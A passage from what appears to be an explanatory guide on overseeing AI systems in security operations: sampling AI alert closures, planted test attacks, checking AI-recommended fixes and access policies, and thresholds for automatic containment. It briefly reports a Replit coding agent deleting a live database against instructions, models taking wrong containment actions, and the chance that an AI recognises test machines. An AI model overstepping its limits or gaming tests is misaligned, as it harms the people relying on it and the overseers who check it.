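A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p. Ten minutes per alert is optimistic. At the 75-minute average from Prophet's survey, even the 299 alerts would take 374 hours.

If a team checks 299 closed alerts and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closures were wrong. If the AI closes 1,000 alerts a day, that could still mean nearly ten wrong closures a day.

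The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every attack. At the detection rates from Microsoft's phishing trial, the number of alerts rises from 299 to 360 for a reviewer who can't see the AI's verdict (83% caught) and to 554 for one who can (54% caught). Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided therefore makes sense.

### Sampling by group

Random sampling works for finding common errors, such as misclassifying one frequent type of alert, but it is nearly useless for finding a single serious intrusion. If an AI closes 100,000 alerts in a month and only one of them is evidence of a break-in, a random sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

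A stratified sample improves the odds by dividing the closed alerts into groups and checking more of the groups where a mistake is likely or would do a lot of damage. Here is how a team might spend 300 checks on a week's 10,000 closures:

| Group | Closed | Checked | Expected in a plain random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts and key servers | 50 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Alert types the AI hasn't closed before | 40 | 40 | 1.2 |
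| Closed after searches that found nothing | 300 | 100 | 9 |
| Everything else | 9,610 | 110 | 288.3 |

The third group exists because of the errors that Tsegai and colleagues found. To form it, the team needs the AI system to store the searches behind each closure and their results. The system should also record which model version closed each alert, so that the team can reopen similar closures if it finds a fault.

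If the reviewer of a stratified sample finds two attacks among the 100 alerts checked in the third group, the best estimate for that group is six attacks, because the team checked only a third of it. Dividing all the attacks found by 300 would give a misleading error rate for the week.

Grouping helps only if the team guesses correctly where the mistakes are. An intruder who looks like an ordinary user will be in the last group, where the team checks about one alert in 87.

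### Planting test attacks

A team can test the AI without waiting for a real attack by staging a harmless one. For example, on a spare laptop, it might open a Word document that starts PowerShell with a scrambled command and downloads an empty file. The team knows this should raise an alert, so if the AI closes that alert, it has definitely made an error.

Planting test attacks is a way to measure what share of attacks the AI closes, which is hard to learn from a sample of closures when real attacks are rare. The sampling formula applies here too, with p as the share of attacks closed. An AI that closes none of 59 independent planted attacks probably closes fewer than 5% of attacks like them. If it closes none of 25, the rate could still be as high as 11%. So it isn't very surprising that Gemini 4 closed none of the 25 attacks in Canale's first three runs and then closed four in the next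 three runs.

The tests need to be varied, because running one attack 59 times mostly shows how the AI handles that attack. They should also include attacks that nobody used to set up the system. Canale's recommended pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types he had tuned its detection rules for, but only 17% of other attacks. Most SOCs could expect some drop, though perhaps a smaller one.

It is also worth giving some test attacks a cover story and running them from ordinary-looking machines. If every test comes from a laptop called TEST-01, the AI may use the name to identify tests.

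Canale recommends replaying simulated attacks every night to catch changes in the system. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which every model update must reach a minimum recall in a test before it goes live. Vendors can change the model behind a product without changing anything the analyst sees, so a SOC should repeat its tests after each update.

### Four rules for closing alerts

A SOC can let the AI investigate and recommend but leave every closure to a person. This suits a team with a manageable queue, or one that would suffer badly from a single missed attack. It is also a good way to start with any new product, because each disagreement between the analyst and the AI shows where one of them is wrong. The drawback is the workload. In Canale's simulation, having a person review every alert took 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks. An automatic policy, under which the AI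 also isolated suspected attackers, took six reviews a day but contained only 17. If analysts are so busy that they approve the AI's recommendations without checking them, the AI is in effect deciding which alerts to close.

Another rule lets the AI close only named types of alert, under stated conditions. One entry might cover scans by the company's own vulnerability scanner, from its usual address and at the scheduled time. Colleagues can challenge and test each entry. The list can also save a lot of work. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, three types with no attacks among them made up 59% of all alerts. But most of those were successful email logins, and an attacker with a stolen password also logs in successfully. The team therefore needs to know why a type is safe, because a clean record may mean only that nobody has attacked that way yet. Some entries need only an ordinary filter, not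 an LLM.

The AI can also reorder the queue without closing anything. Analysts start at the top, and whatever they don't reach stays marked as unread. This is the easiest rule to defend in a team that already leaves many alerts unread, if the new order is better than the old one. In Canale's simulation, a team that opened only the ten highest-ranked cases a day found 46% of attacks when the better detection software ranked them, and 25% when conventional rules did. If the team never gets to the bottom of the queue, it will miss an attack the AI ranks last, just as if the AI had closed the alert. Analysts should therefore spend some of their time on alerts picked at random from the bottom.

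The last option is to let the AI close alerts broadly and check a sample. This saves the most time, and for a company with thousands of alerts a day it may be the only way to examine every one. It is also the riskiest option, because sampling measures mistakes without preventing them. By the time a reviewer finds a wrong closure, the attacker may have been inside for a week. The team should decide beforehand how it will respond, for example by reopening every similar closure from the past month and stopping the AI from closing that type of alert.

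A SOC can set different rules for different types of alert. A cautious team could begin with no automatic closures, use a few weeks of analysts' decisions and planted attacks to find the types that the AI handles well, and add those types one at a time to the list of alerts it may close. Alerts caused by the vulnerability scanner would probably qualify early. An alert about Word starting PowerShell should stay with a person because the harmless cases look too much like the attack.

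## Testing recommended fixes and security policies before applying them

If the analyst confirms that the alert on the finance laptop is an attack, the AI assistant will usually recommend a fix. A wrong fix can break working systems, or leave the attacker in place while the ticket is marked resolved. An analyst can catch most of these errors before applying the fix, but every check delays a response that may be urgent.

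### How each kind of advice can go wrong

| Advice | How it can be wrong | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Other services share it, or the attacker has moved | Outage, or a false sense of safety |
| Isolate a machine | It is the wrong one, or one of several infected ones | Outage, or a warned attacker |
| Disable an account | Automated jobs use it, or the attacker's open session survives | Failed jobs, or an attacker who is still logged in |
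| Apply a patch | It is for another version, or the attacker is already inside | Crashes, or a false sense of safety |
| Change a firewall rule | It conflicts with an existing rule | New exposure, or a rule that does nothing |
| Write a cloud access policy | It grants more than the task needs | New exposure |
| Suppress a detection | The filter also matches attacks | Missed intrusions |

Isolating one compromised machine can warn an intruder who controls others, and the intruder may then switch tools or start destroying data. Following advice to wipe or restart a machine can also destroy evidence, because its memory may hold the only record of what the attacker ran.

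Suppressing false alarms can also hide real attacks. Suppose a PowerShell rule raises 40 false alarms a week because of a software installer, and the assistant recommends ignoring any PowerShell command launched from the installer's folder. The false alarms stop, but an attacker who copies a program into that folder can now run PowerShell without setting off the rule.

A model can also identify an attack correctly and then act against the wrong targets. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models on simulated incidents with misleading evidence. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 33 of its 40 incidents. It looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions.

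In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced the wrong actions only to 1.3 a day, out of 14.

### Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response recommends containment actions to thousands of customers. Microsoft's paper *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) reports results for the product and describes how it chooses between containing a user account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine. The recommendations come from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, rather than an LLM. The model was trained on how customers' analysts had responded to earlier alerts.

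The model's average F1 score on unseen alerts was 0.99, but the test included only alerts on which analysts had taken one of the three actions. It therefore measured how well the model predicted which action they chose, not whether they needed to act. In one large region, analysts contained the account in 86% of cases, so a tool that always recommended containment would have matched them that often. If analysts contained an account unnecessarily, a recommendation to do the same still counted as correct.

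In live use, the model's coverage averaged 62%, partly because many alerts require other actions. Blocking addresses and quarantining files were still in development. Users responded positively to 89% of the product's recommendations of all kinds, but analysts also accept wrong advice.

Limiting the model to three reversible actions makes its mistakes easier to contain than those of an LLM that can propose any change. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a newer test of this advice. Its *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a different system, which looks for hidden attacks.

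### Firewall and detection rules

A new firewall rule can contradict one of hundreds of existing rules. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested whether LLMs detect such conflicts, using 2,224 artificial examples based on real network layouts. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, were small or are now dated. They missed 32–58% of the conflicts according to the detailed results, or 35–48% according to the abstract. The fine-tuned model rarely flagged a safe rule but missed 57% of the conflicts. A random forest missed only 6%, although it wrongly flagged 16% of the safe rules.

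The LLMs often lacked facts about the network. For example, one rule blocks the group "dorms" and a new rule allows a particular computer. The rules conflict because the computer belongs to that group, but their text doesn't show this. Zhang and colleagues then built a system in which the model has to look up group members, network routes and link capacities before answering. This cut the share of missed conflicts by more than 30 percentage points.

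Another approach is to have ordinary software write the final rule instead of the LLM. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a design in which the LLM fills in a fixed form, and the software turns the form into a firewall rule and verifies it. An extra filter can reject dangerous patterns, such as a rule that lets any machine connect to any other.

LLMs also write rules for detecting attacks. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts reviewed such rules and, in one of the simpler scenarios, judged 70% wrong or in need of changes. One rule watched port 22 for a product that uses port 2222. A rule like that loads without an error but is likely to miss the attack, so the team wrongly believes it is protected.

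A rule can also be correct but too narrow. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) found that LLM-written email rules produced fewer false positives than human-written ones but caught fewer malicious messages. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the LLM had to write a rule for a single email while the experts aimed to catch a broad type of behaviour.

### Cloud access policies

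An access policy specifies who may do what with which files or systems. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write policies for Amazon's cloud, AWS. When they gave it lists of requests to allow or deny, all 100 policies had valid syntax, and the policies handled an average of 84% of the listed requests correctly.

The researchers then requested 47 policies using loose descriptions in plain English. Most of the resulting policies allowed some requests that the reference policy blocked and blocked some that it allowed. The researchers found that vague descriptions had made the policies too broad. GPT-4 did better when the description named the user, the action and the exact folder in a fixed format.

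Asking a model to explain a policy is a poor way of checking it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested several models by having them explain 587 AWS policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The best model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time. But when the reasoning models predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

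Sign-in policies decide who can log in, from which devices and with what proof of identity. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that suggests such policies. They randomly assigned 162 administrators to work with or without it. Those with the agent averaged 2.66 points out of 4 across four tasks, compared with 1.80 for the others, and took 43% less time to reach the same accuracy.

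The largest gain was in finding missing standard security policies, where the average F1 score rose from 0.15 to 0.46, but many answers were still wrong. An administrator who treats the agent's list as complete could leave a gap open. Bono and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance, so the trial can't show how often people accepted a bad suggestion.

### AI-written vulnerability fixes

Most SOCs install patches from vendors, but a company may ask an LLM to fix a flaw in its own software. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) tested models on 23 real vulnerabilities in Python programs. A fix counted only if it stopped the original exploit, the code that attacks the flaw. The best model fixed five of the 23, and the average success rate was about 7%.

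Ordinary software tests can miss security flaws in AI-generated patches. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined about 320 LLM-written patches for Java programs and found that 24.8% were fully correct, while 51.4% neither fixed the flaw nor kept the program working properly. Another 10.3% passed all the functional tests but left the program open to attack, so an automated build system would probably have accepted them. Among patches for permission flaws, 35% passed the tests but remained insecure.

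In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call a patch like this a "fake fix". They plan to run hidden security tests on patches from 60 developers to see whether LLMs make fake fixes more common. In a pilot with eight PhD students, none of the 16 LLM-assisted submissions were fake fixes, and two of the 16 manual ones were. The sample is far too small to settle the question, but it shows that people also produce fake fixes without an LLM.

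Newer models probably write better patches than these figures suggest. Rerunning the exploit is still a good test, whoever wrote the patch.

Benchmarks of general mitigation advice are further from a SOC's daily work. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes AthenaBench, which gives a model a description of an attack and asks it to recommend mitigations from the ATT&CK catalogue. GPT wrote most of the scenarios, with people involved at critical stages. A model could do well on such a test and still recommend a change that would stop a company's payroll run.

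### Checking the diagnosis and the product

The analyst should first check that the advice addresses a real problem on the right system. Before isolating the finance laptop, the analyst should open the original event and confirm that Word started PowerShell there. If the log gives only an internal IP address, the analyst must also find out which machine had that address at the time. Many networks reassign addresses, so the laptop using it today may not be the infected one.

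If the advice is based on a threat report, the analyst should also check the report's claims against the original source, because even a flawless fix for the wrong vulnerability leaves the company exposed.

The next check is whether the company has the product, version and setting named in the advice. Suppose the assistant recommends an emergency patch for version 9 of a VPN gateway. The inventory lists version 9, but the gateway itself shows version 10 because someone upgraded it last month. The vendor's bulletin then shows whether version 10 has the flaw and, if so, which patch it needs. It may also show that the flaw affects only customers who have turned on a certain feature.

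### Blocking an address on shared hosting

The analyst then needs to list what depends on the system or address the change would affect. For example, a report names the IP address the finance laptop downloaded its file from, and the assistant recommends blocking it at the company's firewall. The public ownership record shows that the address belongs to a web-hosting company, so it may be shared by many unrelated sites.

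The analyst searches 90 days of web traffic logs for the address and groups the results by site:

| Site | Company machines that used it |
|---|---|
| Attacker's domain | 1 |
| Pension provider's portal | 212 |
| Courier's booking page | 9 |

Blocking the IP address would have cut off the pension portal and the courier along with the attacker. Blocking the attacker's domain by name avoids this and still works if the attacker moves the domain to another address. The team can also block the malicious file by its hash. Neither measure stops malware that connects directly to the IP address, so the team needs to check for that before deciding the narrower block is enough.

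The search took a few minutes and caught the error before anything changed. Such a search works only if the logs cover the right period and record site names. An annual tax filing wouldn't appear in 90 days of logs, so for an important system it is also worth asking the people who run it.

For an account, the equivalent check is to look for scheduled jobs and services that log in with it. For a server, the analyst can check which other machines connect to it and when, since a server that looks idle in the afternoon may run the backups at midnight.

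### A policy that works but grants too much

An access policy needs a different test. Suppose a nightly script must read files in a storage bucket called "finance-reports", and the assistant writes a policy that allows any action on every bucket whose name starts with "finance-". This policy grants more access than the script needs, but running the script would not reveal the problem because it finishes without errors.

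The company has three such buckets. For simplicity, assume there are only three possible actions:

| Bucket | Read | Write | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| finance-reports | Requested | Excess | Excess |
| finance-payroll | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| finance-backups | Excess | Excess | Excess |

The policy grants nine permissions, but the script needs only one. An attacker who takes over the script could read everyone's salary and delete the backups. Running the script can't reveal the extra permissions because the script never uses them.

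A deterministic tool can find the excess by calculating exactly what the policy allows. Let A be the set of requests the policy allows and R the set of requests the administrator wants it to allow. The tool looks for:

- R − A: requests that should work but don't
- A − R: requests that work but shouldn't

The policy is correct if R − A and A − R are both empty. In the example, R − A is empty, so the script runs, but A − R contains eight permissions.

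Real policies can cover too many possible requests to list. The tool instead turns both policies into logical formulas and searches for a request that one allows and the other blocks, such as deleting a file from finance-payroll. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can make this kind of comparison. Batfish, an open-source tool, runs similar checks on firewall and router settings.

Someone still has to define what the policy should allow. Vatsa and colleagues argue that an administrator who can do this exactly doesn't need an LLM to write the policy, while one who can't has nothing to check the result against. That is too pessimistic for everyday use, because an administrator can often state a few firm limits without specifying everything. The rule "This script must never delete files or open payroll data" is enough to reject the example policy.

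The same researchers also built PolicySummarizer, a tool that helps people see a policy's full scope. It calculates which files a policy gives access to, has an LLM shorten the description of those files, and rejects the short version if it differs too much from the original. They tested it with 41 students and software engineers. Only 25 listed everything a broad policy allowed when they read the policy itself, but all 41 did with the tool. Everyone read the raw policy first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

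Another way to define R is to look at the program that will use the policy. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes a tool that reads a cloud application's code, lists the services it calls and compares the permissions those calls need with the ones the policy grants. This could reduce the example policy to read access. But if the code uses more access than it should, the tool will count the excess as necessary.

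### Running a change in log-only mode

Many security products have a log-only or report-only mode, which records what a new rule would have blocked without blocking it. Microsoft's sign-in agent, for example, can create a policy in report-only mode for an administrator to review. In the shared-hosting example, a day in log-only mode would probably have shown that the rule would block the pension portal, even if nobody had searched the old logs.

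The test has to run long enough to include infrequent but important work. A one-week test in the middle of the month, for example, may miss the payroll run. Log-only mode also can't show that an access policy is too generous, because excess permissions don't cause errors.

During an attack, a rule that only records traffic doesn't protect anyone, so the team should isolate the infected laptop before starting the test.

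A patch can't be run in log-only mode, so it has to be tested on a test machine or in a simulated copy of the network. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an LLM's proposed actions are consistent with the system's constraints and the predicted results. It holds back actions that aren't consistent enough and gathers feedback, for example by trying them in a simulated copy. On four public datasets, this shortened recovery times by up to 30% compared with leading LLMs. Testing in a simulated copy will miss any dependencies that the copy doesn't include.

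### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers at many large organisations, caused one of the largest computer outages in history. AI-written advice played no part in it. The update contained new detection data for Windows that used a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

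CrowdStrike had an automated check for such updates, but according to its analysis, a bug in the check let the faulty file through. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its online Windows customers at once. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but the delay didn't apply to detection data, so it didn't protect them.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

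Testing CrowdStrike's update file on a small group of machines first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. The company later introduced staged releases for this type of update and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

There don't seem to be any publicly documented outages or exposures caused by a SOC following AI-written advice. This is only weak evidence that such advice is safe, because companies rarely publish the details of their mistakes, and an incident report may not mention that an LLM suggested the change.

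The known cases of harm come from outside security operations. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it not to make changes. The agent acted by itself, so the incident is weak evidence about advice that a person reviews first.

### Applying a change in stages

Bono and colleagues describe a five-stage rollout for sign-in policies. It starts with a very small, low-risk group, then adds a few more small groups, then small and medium-sized technical teams, then larger business departments, and finally everyone else. After each stage, the team checks for failed logins or other problems before continuing.

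The first group of machines to receive a patch can easily be too small to reveal a problem. If a patch crashes one machine in 50, there is a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance that a random group of 20 machines will have no crashes. It takes 149 machines to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A deliberate mix of old and new laptops from different departments is more informative than 20 identical machines in the IT office.

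Delaying a fix to test it also leaves systems exposed for longer. *SoK* (2026) reports that researchers have shown attackers could build exploits from published fixes within hours, and cites a Verizon finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the VPN gateway, a five-week rollout is probably worse than the risk of a bad patch. The team could instead give each stage an hour, or restrict access to the gateway while it tests.

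### Preparing the reversal

Before applying a change to the first machine, the team should save the current settings, write down the exact steps for undoing the change and name someone who is available to carry them out.

The reversal must also work when the change has gone wrong. An administrator who changes a firewall remotely may lose the connection needed to change it back. Some devices can restore the old settings automatically unless the administrator confirms the new ones within a few minutes. In the CrowdStrike outage, the company had a correct file ready, but machines that failed to start couldn't download it.

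Trying the reversal on the first group is worthwhile, because uninstalling a patch may not undo its changes to a database. Wiping a machine can't be reversed, so a team that may need the disk and memory as evidence should copy them first.

### Confirming that the threat has gone

A message confirming that a change was installed doesn't show that the attack has stopped. On the finance laptop, the malicious command set a file to run at every login. After the clean-up, the analyst should log in again, confirm that the file doesn't run, and search for the attacker's domain on every machine, going back at least to the first infection.

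After applying a patch, the team can run the exploit on an isolated copy of the system, or use a vulnerability scanner if a safe exploit isn't available. The team should also look for anything the attacker left behind, such as the web shells that survived patching on Exchange servers. After disabling an account, it should end open sessions and check for new accounts the attacker may have created.

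A team that suppresses a detection should test that change separately. It can run the harmless installer that caused the false alarm to confirm that it no longer triggers one, then stage an attack that starts PowerShell from a Word document to confirm that the attack still does. If neither raises an alarm, the filter is too broad and the team should remove it.

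## Deciding which actions may run without prior approval

Testing a fix, applying it in stages and preparing to reverse it can take hours, but an attacker may need only minutes. Many security products can therefore contain threats automatically. A SOC can require a person to approve an action before it runs (prior approval). It can also let actions run automatically while a person watches and can stop or reverse them (supervision).

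### How fast AI-assisted attacks move

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first machine they entered to a second. The fastest took 27 seconds. In 2018 the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

If a SOC takes 5 minutes to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 20 to find someone who can approve isolating the machine, the approval arrives after 35 minutes. By then, going by CrowdStrike's average, the attacker has already moved to another machine. CrowdStrike links attackers' faster pace to AI, but its average covers criminal intrusions in general, not only those that used AI.

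Individual cases show more directly what AI contributes. The iXBT article, citing CrowdStrike's research, describes a campaign against healthcare organisations in Argentina in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after its first attempt failed. Seventeen minutes later, it had five password hashes from a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents did work in less than ten hours that would normally take human teams about two weeks. A person still set the objectives and made the important decisions.

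Agents also let attackers work on many victims at once. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-linked group used them against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A CrowdStrike executive quoted in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while this campaign could exceed 1,500.

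Other evidence is less alarming. Help Net Security also describes a campaign Kaspersky investigated, in which an agent secured its foothold and surveyed the machine within two minutes but needed three to four days to take over the network's administrator accounts. In a test by the security firm Ensign, reported in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, all ten AI models broke into the target system, but at least half then struggled to steal passwords and move between systems consistently.

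Some of the acceleration has little to do with AI. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report attributes this to the first group increasingly installing the second group's malware during the original infection. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, also found that intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and faster containment does not shorten that period.

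Nearly all these figures come from security vendors. They show that some attacks move faster than a slow approval process, but they don't compare companies that contain threats automatically with companies that wait for a person to approve containment.

### The case for acting without approval

Vendors argue most forcefully for speed. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* claims that defending at human speed against machine-speed attacks "isn't feasible", and then promotes Google's own defence product.

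Supporters also argue that there is too much work for the available staff. Prophet Security, a vendor, argues in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that computer systems grow more complex much faster than security teams grow. It says its own product is more than 98% accurate but doesn't explain how it measured that. Some security chiefs also told Thurner and colleagues that automation is essential because their systems raise billions of alerts a day, a figure that probably includes raw events. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already uses an LLM to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

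Some mistakes are also easy to undo. One analyst in the same study considered a delayed response riskier than a wrong one, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

### The case for asking a person first

Another analyst in the study called automated actions too risky, and models' lack of local knowledge is a good reason to agree. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to a system that has no information about the backup schedule. If the model had been allowed to act, it could have stopped the backups, leaving the company less able to recover from a ransomware attack.

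The same manager worried that a wrong containment action could block a business partner's domain or isolate a critical server. Such errors can do far more damage than locking an account, and they are hard to undo if orders or payments fail in the meantime.

Opponents also argue that someone has to answer for the decision. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of BlueVoyant says AI should speed up analysis while people remain accountable for decisions. BlueVoyant, a security services company, also has a commercial interest, since it sells the work of human analysts.

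Much of the disagreement about automation arises because people are picturing different actions. A person can reasonably favour automation for an office worker's account but oppose it for a payment server. Comparing the downsides of each action makes the disagreement easier to settle.

### A threshold for acting at once

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the extra loss if it is real and the team waits for approval, and D the loss from the disruption if it is not real.

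Acting at once is a mistake only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Waiting is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

p × L > (1 − p) × D

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > D ÷ (D + L)

The formula doesn't include the disruption from a justified action, because the team would have to isolate a truly infected server anyway. L includes only the damage done between the alert and the approval, so it is much smaller than the total damage from a breach.

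Suppose that wrongly locking an employee's account costs $200 in lost work, and that leaving a stolen account open until someone approves the lock costs $5,000. Locking the account without waiting for approval then has the lower expected cost if the chance that it is stolen is above 200 ÷ 5,200, or 3.8%. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $180 for locking and $500 for waiting.

Suppose that wrongly isolating a production server costs $50,000, and waiting for approval during a real attack costs $20,000. The team should isolate the server without approval only if the chance of a real attack is above 50,000 ÷ 70,000, or 71%. At a 50% chance, isolating has an expected cost of $25,000 and waiting has an expected cost of $10,000, so the team should ask first.

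A team can also avoid the choice by reducing L or D. An approver who answers in minutes reduces L. If that cuts the loss from waiting to $5,000, the threshold for the server rises to 91%, and there is little reason to automate the isolation. A narrower action reduces D. Blocking only the server's connections to addresses it has never contacted before might cost $5,000 if the alarm is false. With L at $20,000, that step is worth taking at any probability above 20%.

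### Estimating the probability

The rule needs a trustworthy p, and the tests on threat reports suggest that a model's stated confidence usually isn't one.

A team can estimate p from its own records instead. If analysts investigated 200 alerts of one type and 12 were real, the estimate is 6%, which is above the threshold for locking an account. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10%, so even this case is slightly uncertain.

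Records are less helpful for rare alerts. If 12 of 15 server alerts were real, the estimate is 80%, but the plausible range runs from about 55% to 93%. The 71% threshold is inside that range, so the team can't tell whether automatic isolation would save money.

Some evidence justifies a high p without a long history. A decoy is a fake file or login that no employee has a reason to use, so an alert from one rarely has a harmless cause. The Straits Times reports that Horizon3, a security company, tested 21 AI models and found that they fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. The company's chief executive concedes that a capable attacker may still recognise a decoy. A decoy alert is still a good trigger for isolating a laptop, provided the team has excluded its own scanners and backup software.

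### Uncertain losses

The losses are estimates too, and the threshold can change a great deal with them:

| Action | Cost of a wrong action (D) | Loss from waiting (L) | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | $200 | $1,000 | 17% |
| Lock an account | $200 | $5,000 | 3.8% |
| Lock an account | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Isolate a production server | $50,000 | $5,000 | 91% |
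| Isolate a production server | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |
| Isolate a production server | $50,000 | $200,000 | 20% |

For the account, the decision is fairly robust because even the highest threshold is low. For the server, an alert with a 50% chance of being real should lead to isolation under one estimate and to a phone call under the other two. When plausible estimates lead to different actions, a person who knows what the server is doing that day should decide.

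Averages also hide how much the harm varies between people. A locked account is a nuisance for most employees, but it could be dangerous if it belongs to a doctor on a night shift. A low threshold also means that most actions affect innocent people. At exactly 3.8%, 25 of every 26 locks would be wrong. Employees who lose access every month may start sharing passwords to get around the locks, and the $200 doesn't include that risk.

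### When one error repeats across many machines

The formula treats each alert as a separate decision, but one faulty judgement can affect thousands of machines at once. Suppose a software update makes 2,000 laptops look infected, and the system locks every user's account. At $200 each, the locks cost $400,000, but the real cost would be higher because a help desk that unlocks 30 accounts an hour would need almost 67 hours to restore them all.

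A cap limits this damage. If the system may lock only 20 accounts an hour without approval, a mistake in the first hour costs about $4,000 and takes 40 minutes of help desk time. The team can base the cap on how many wrong actions it could reverse in an hour and how much disruption the business would tolerate.

Caps can delay the response to a real emergency. If ransomware is spreading across 300 laptops and the cap is ten, the other 290 have to wait for a person's approval. Reaching the cap should therefore alert an approver immediately, and the approver should be able to release the remaining actions as a batch after checking a few of them. A company can also set separate caps for different departments, so that an attacker can't use up the whole allowance with noisy attacks on unimportant machines.

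### Responses an attacker can provoke

An attacker who knows how a SOC responds can trigger that response to do damage. Account lockouts have had this weakness for decades. If a system locks an account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who knows the employees' usernames can lock out the whole finance department without breaking in. An attacker can also fake the sender's address on some kinds of network traffic, which could lead an automatic system to block a business partner.

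A low threshold makes this easier because weak evidence is enough to trigger the action. The formula assumes that p describes ordinary alerts, but an attacker can produce as many suspicious-looking events as the system accepts.

The team should ask who could have created the evidence that would trigger an action. Failed logins, incoming emails and text in a web request can come from anyone, so they shouldn't trigger a disruptive action on their own. A program running on a company laptop is harder for an outsider to fake. But an intruder already inside the network may also try to provoke a response, for instance by using a colleague's account to open a decoy file.

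The system also needs a list of things it must never disable without approval, including domain controllers, emergency accounts and the tools the SOC uses to respond. Otherwise an attacker could trick the SOC into locking itself out.

### An approval table

A team can turn these considerations into a table that analysts can use during an incident. The example below is for an imaginary company with 2,000 employees. The caps are illustrative, and a hospital or a bank would choose different ones.

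| Action | Can it be reversed? | Reach | Urgency | Rule | Automatic actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's open sessions | Yes, the user logs in again | One person | High | Supervision | 50 |
| Lock an ordinary account | Yes, through the help desk | One person | High | Supervision | 20 |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, remotely | One person | High | Supervision | 10 |
| Block a domain | Yes, but lost work may stay lost | Whole company | Medium | Prior approval | 0 |
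| Lock an administrator or service account | Yes, but scheduled jobs may fail | Many systems | High | Prior approval within 10 minutes | 0 |
| Isolate a production server | Partly, since interrupted transactions may fail | Customers | High | Prior approval within 10 minutes | 0 |
| Wipe a machine | No | One machine | Low after isolation | Prior approval by two people | 0 |
| Change an industrial control setting | Not always | Physical equipment and people | Varies | Plant operator decides | 0 |

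The finance laptop falls under the third rule. If wrongly isolating it costs $400 and waiting during a real attack costs $20,000, the threshold for isolating it is about a 2% chance that the attack is real. When an alert shows Word starting PowerShell with a scrambled command, the chance is very likely higher than that, so the system can isolate the laptop and let an analyst investigate afterwards.

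The table works only if the system can distinguish an office laptop from a production server. A machine in a finance office may turn out to run the company's invoicing. If the inventory doesn't identify a machine, the system should require approval before isolating it.

Some vendors recommend a similar division. Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that some protective measures, such as preventing a user from opening more sessions, can begin before an investigation is complete. He also said that people should be able to interrupt actions that could disrupt essential systems. Sophos says its software autonomously closes more than half of the cases in its monitoring service. That figure is weak evidence for automatic containment, because closing a case carries different risks from shutting down a system.

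Unit 42 goes further and recommends automated playbooks that cancel passwords, end sessions, stop software releases and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. That makes sense against an attacker who has planted several ways back in, because closing them one by one gives the attacker time to use the others. But the combined action could stop much of a company's work. As one compromise, a person could approve the whole playbook once, and software would then carry out every step within seconds.

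### When nobody answers

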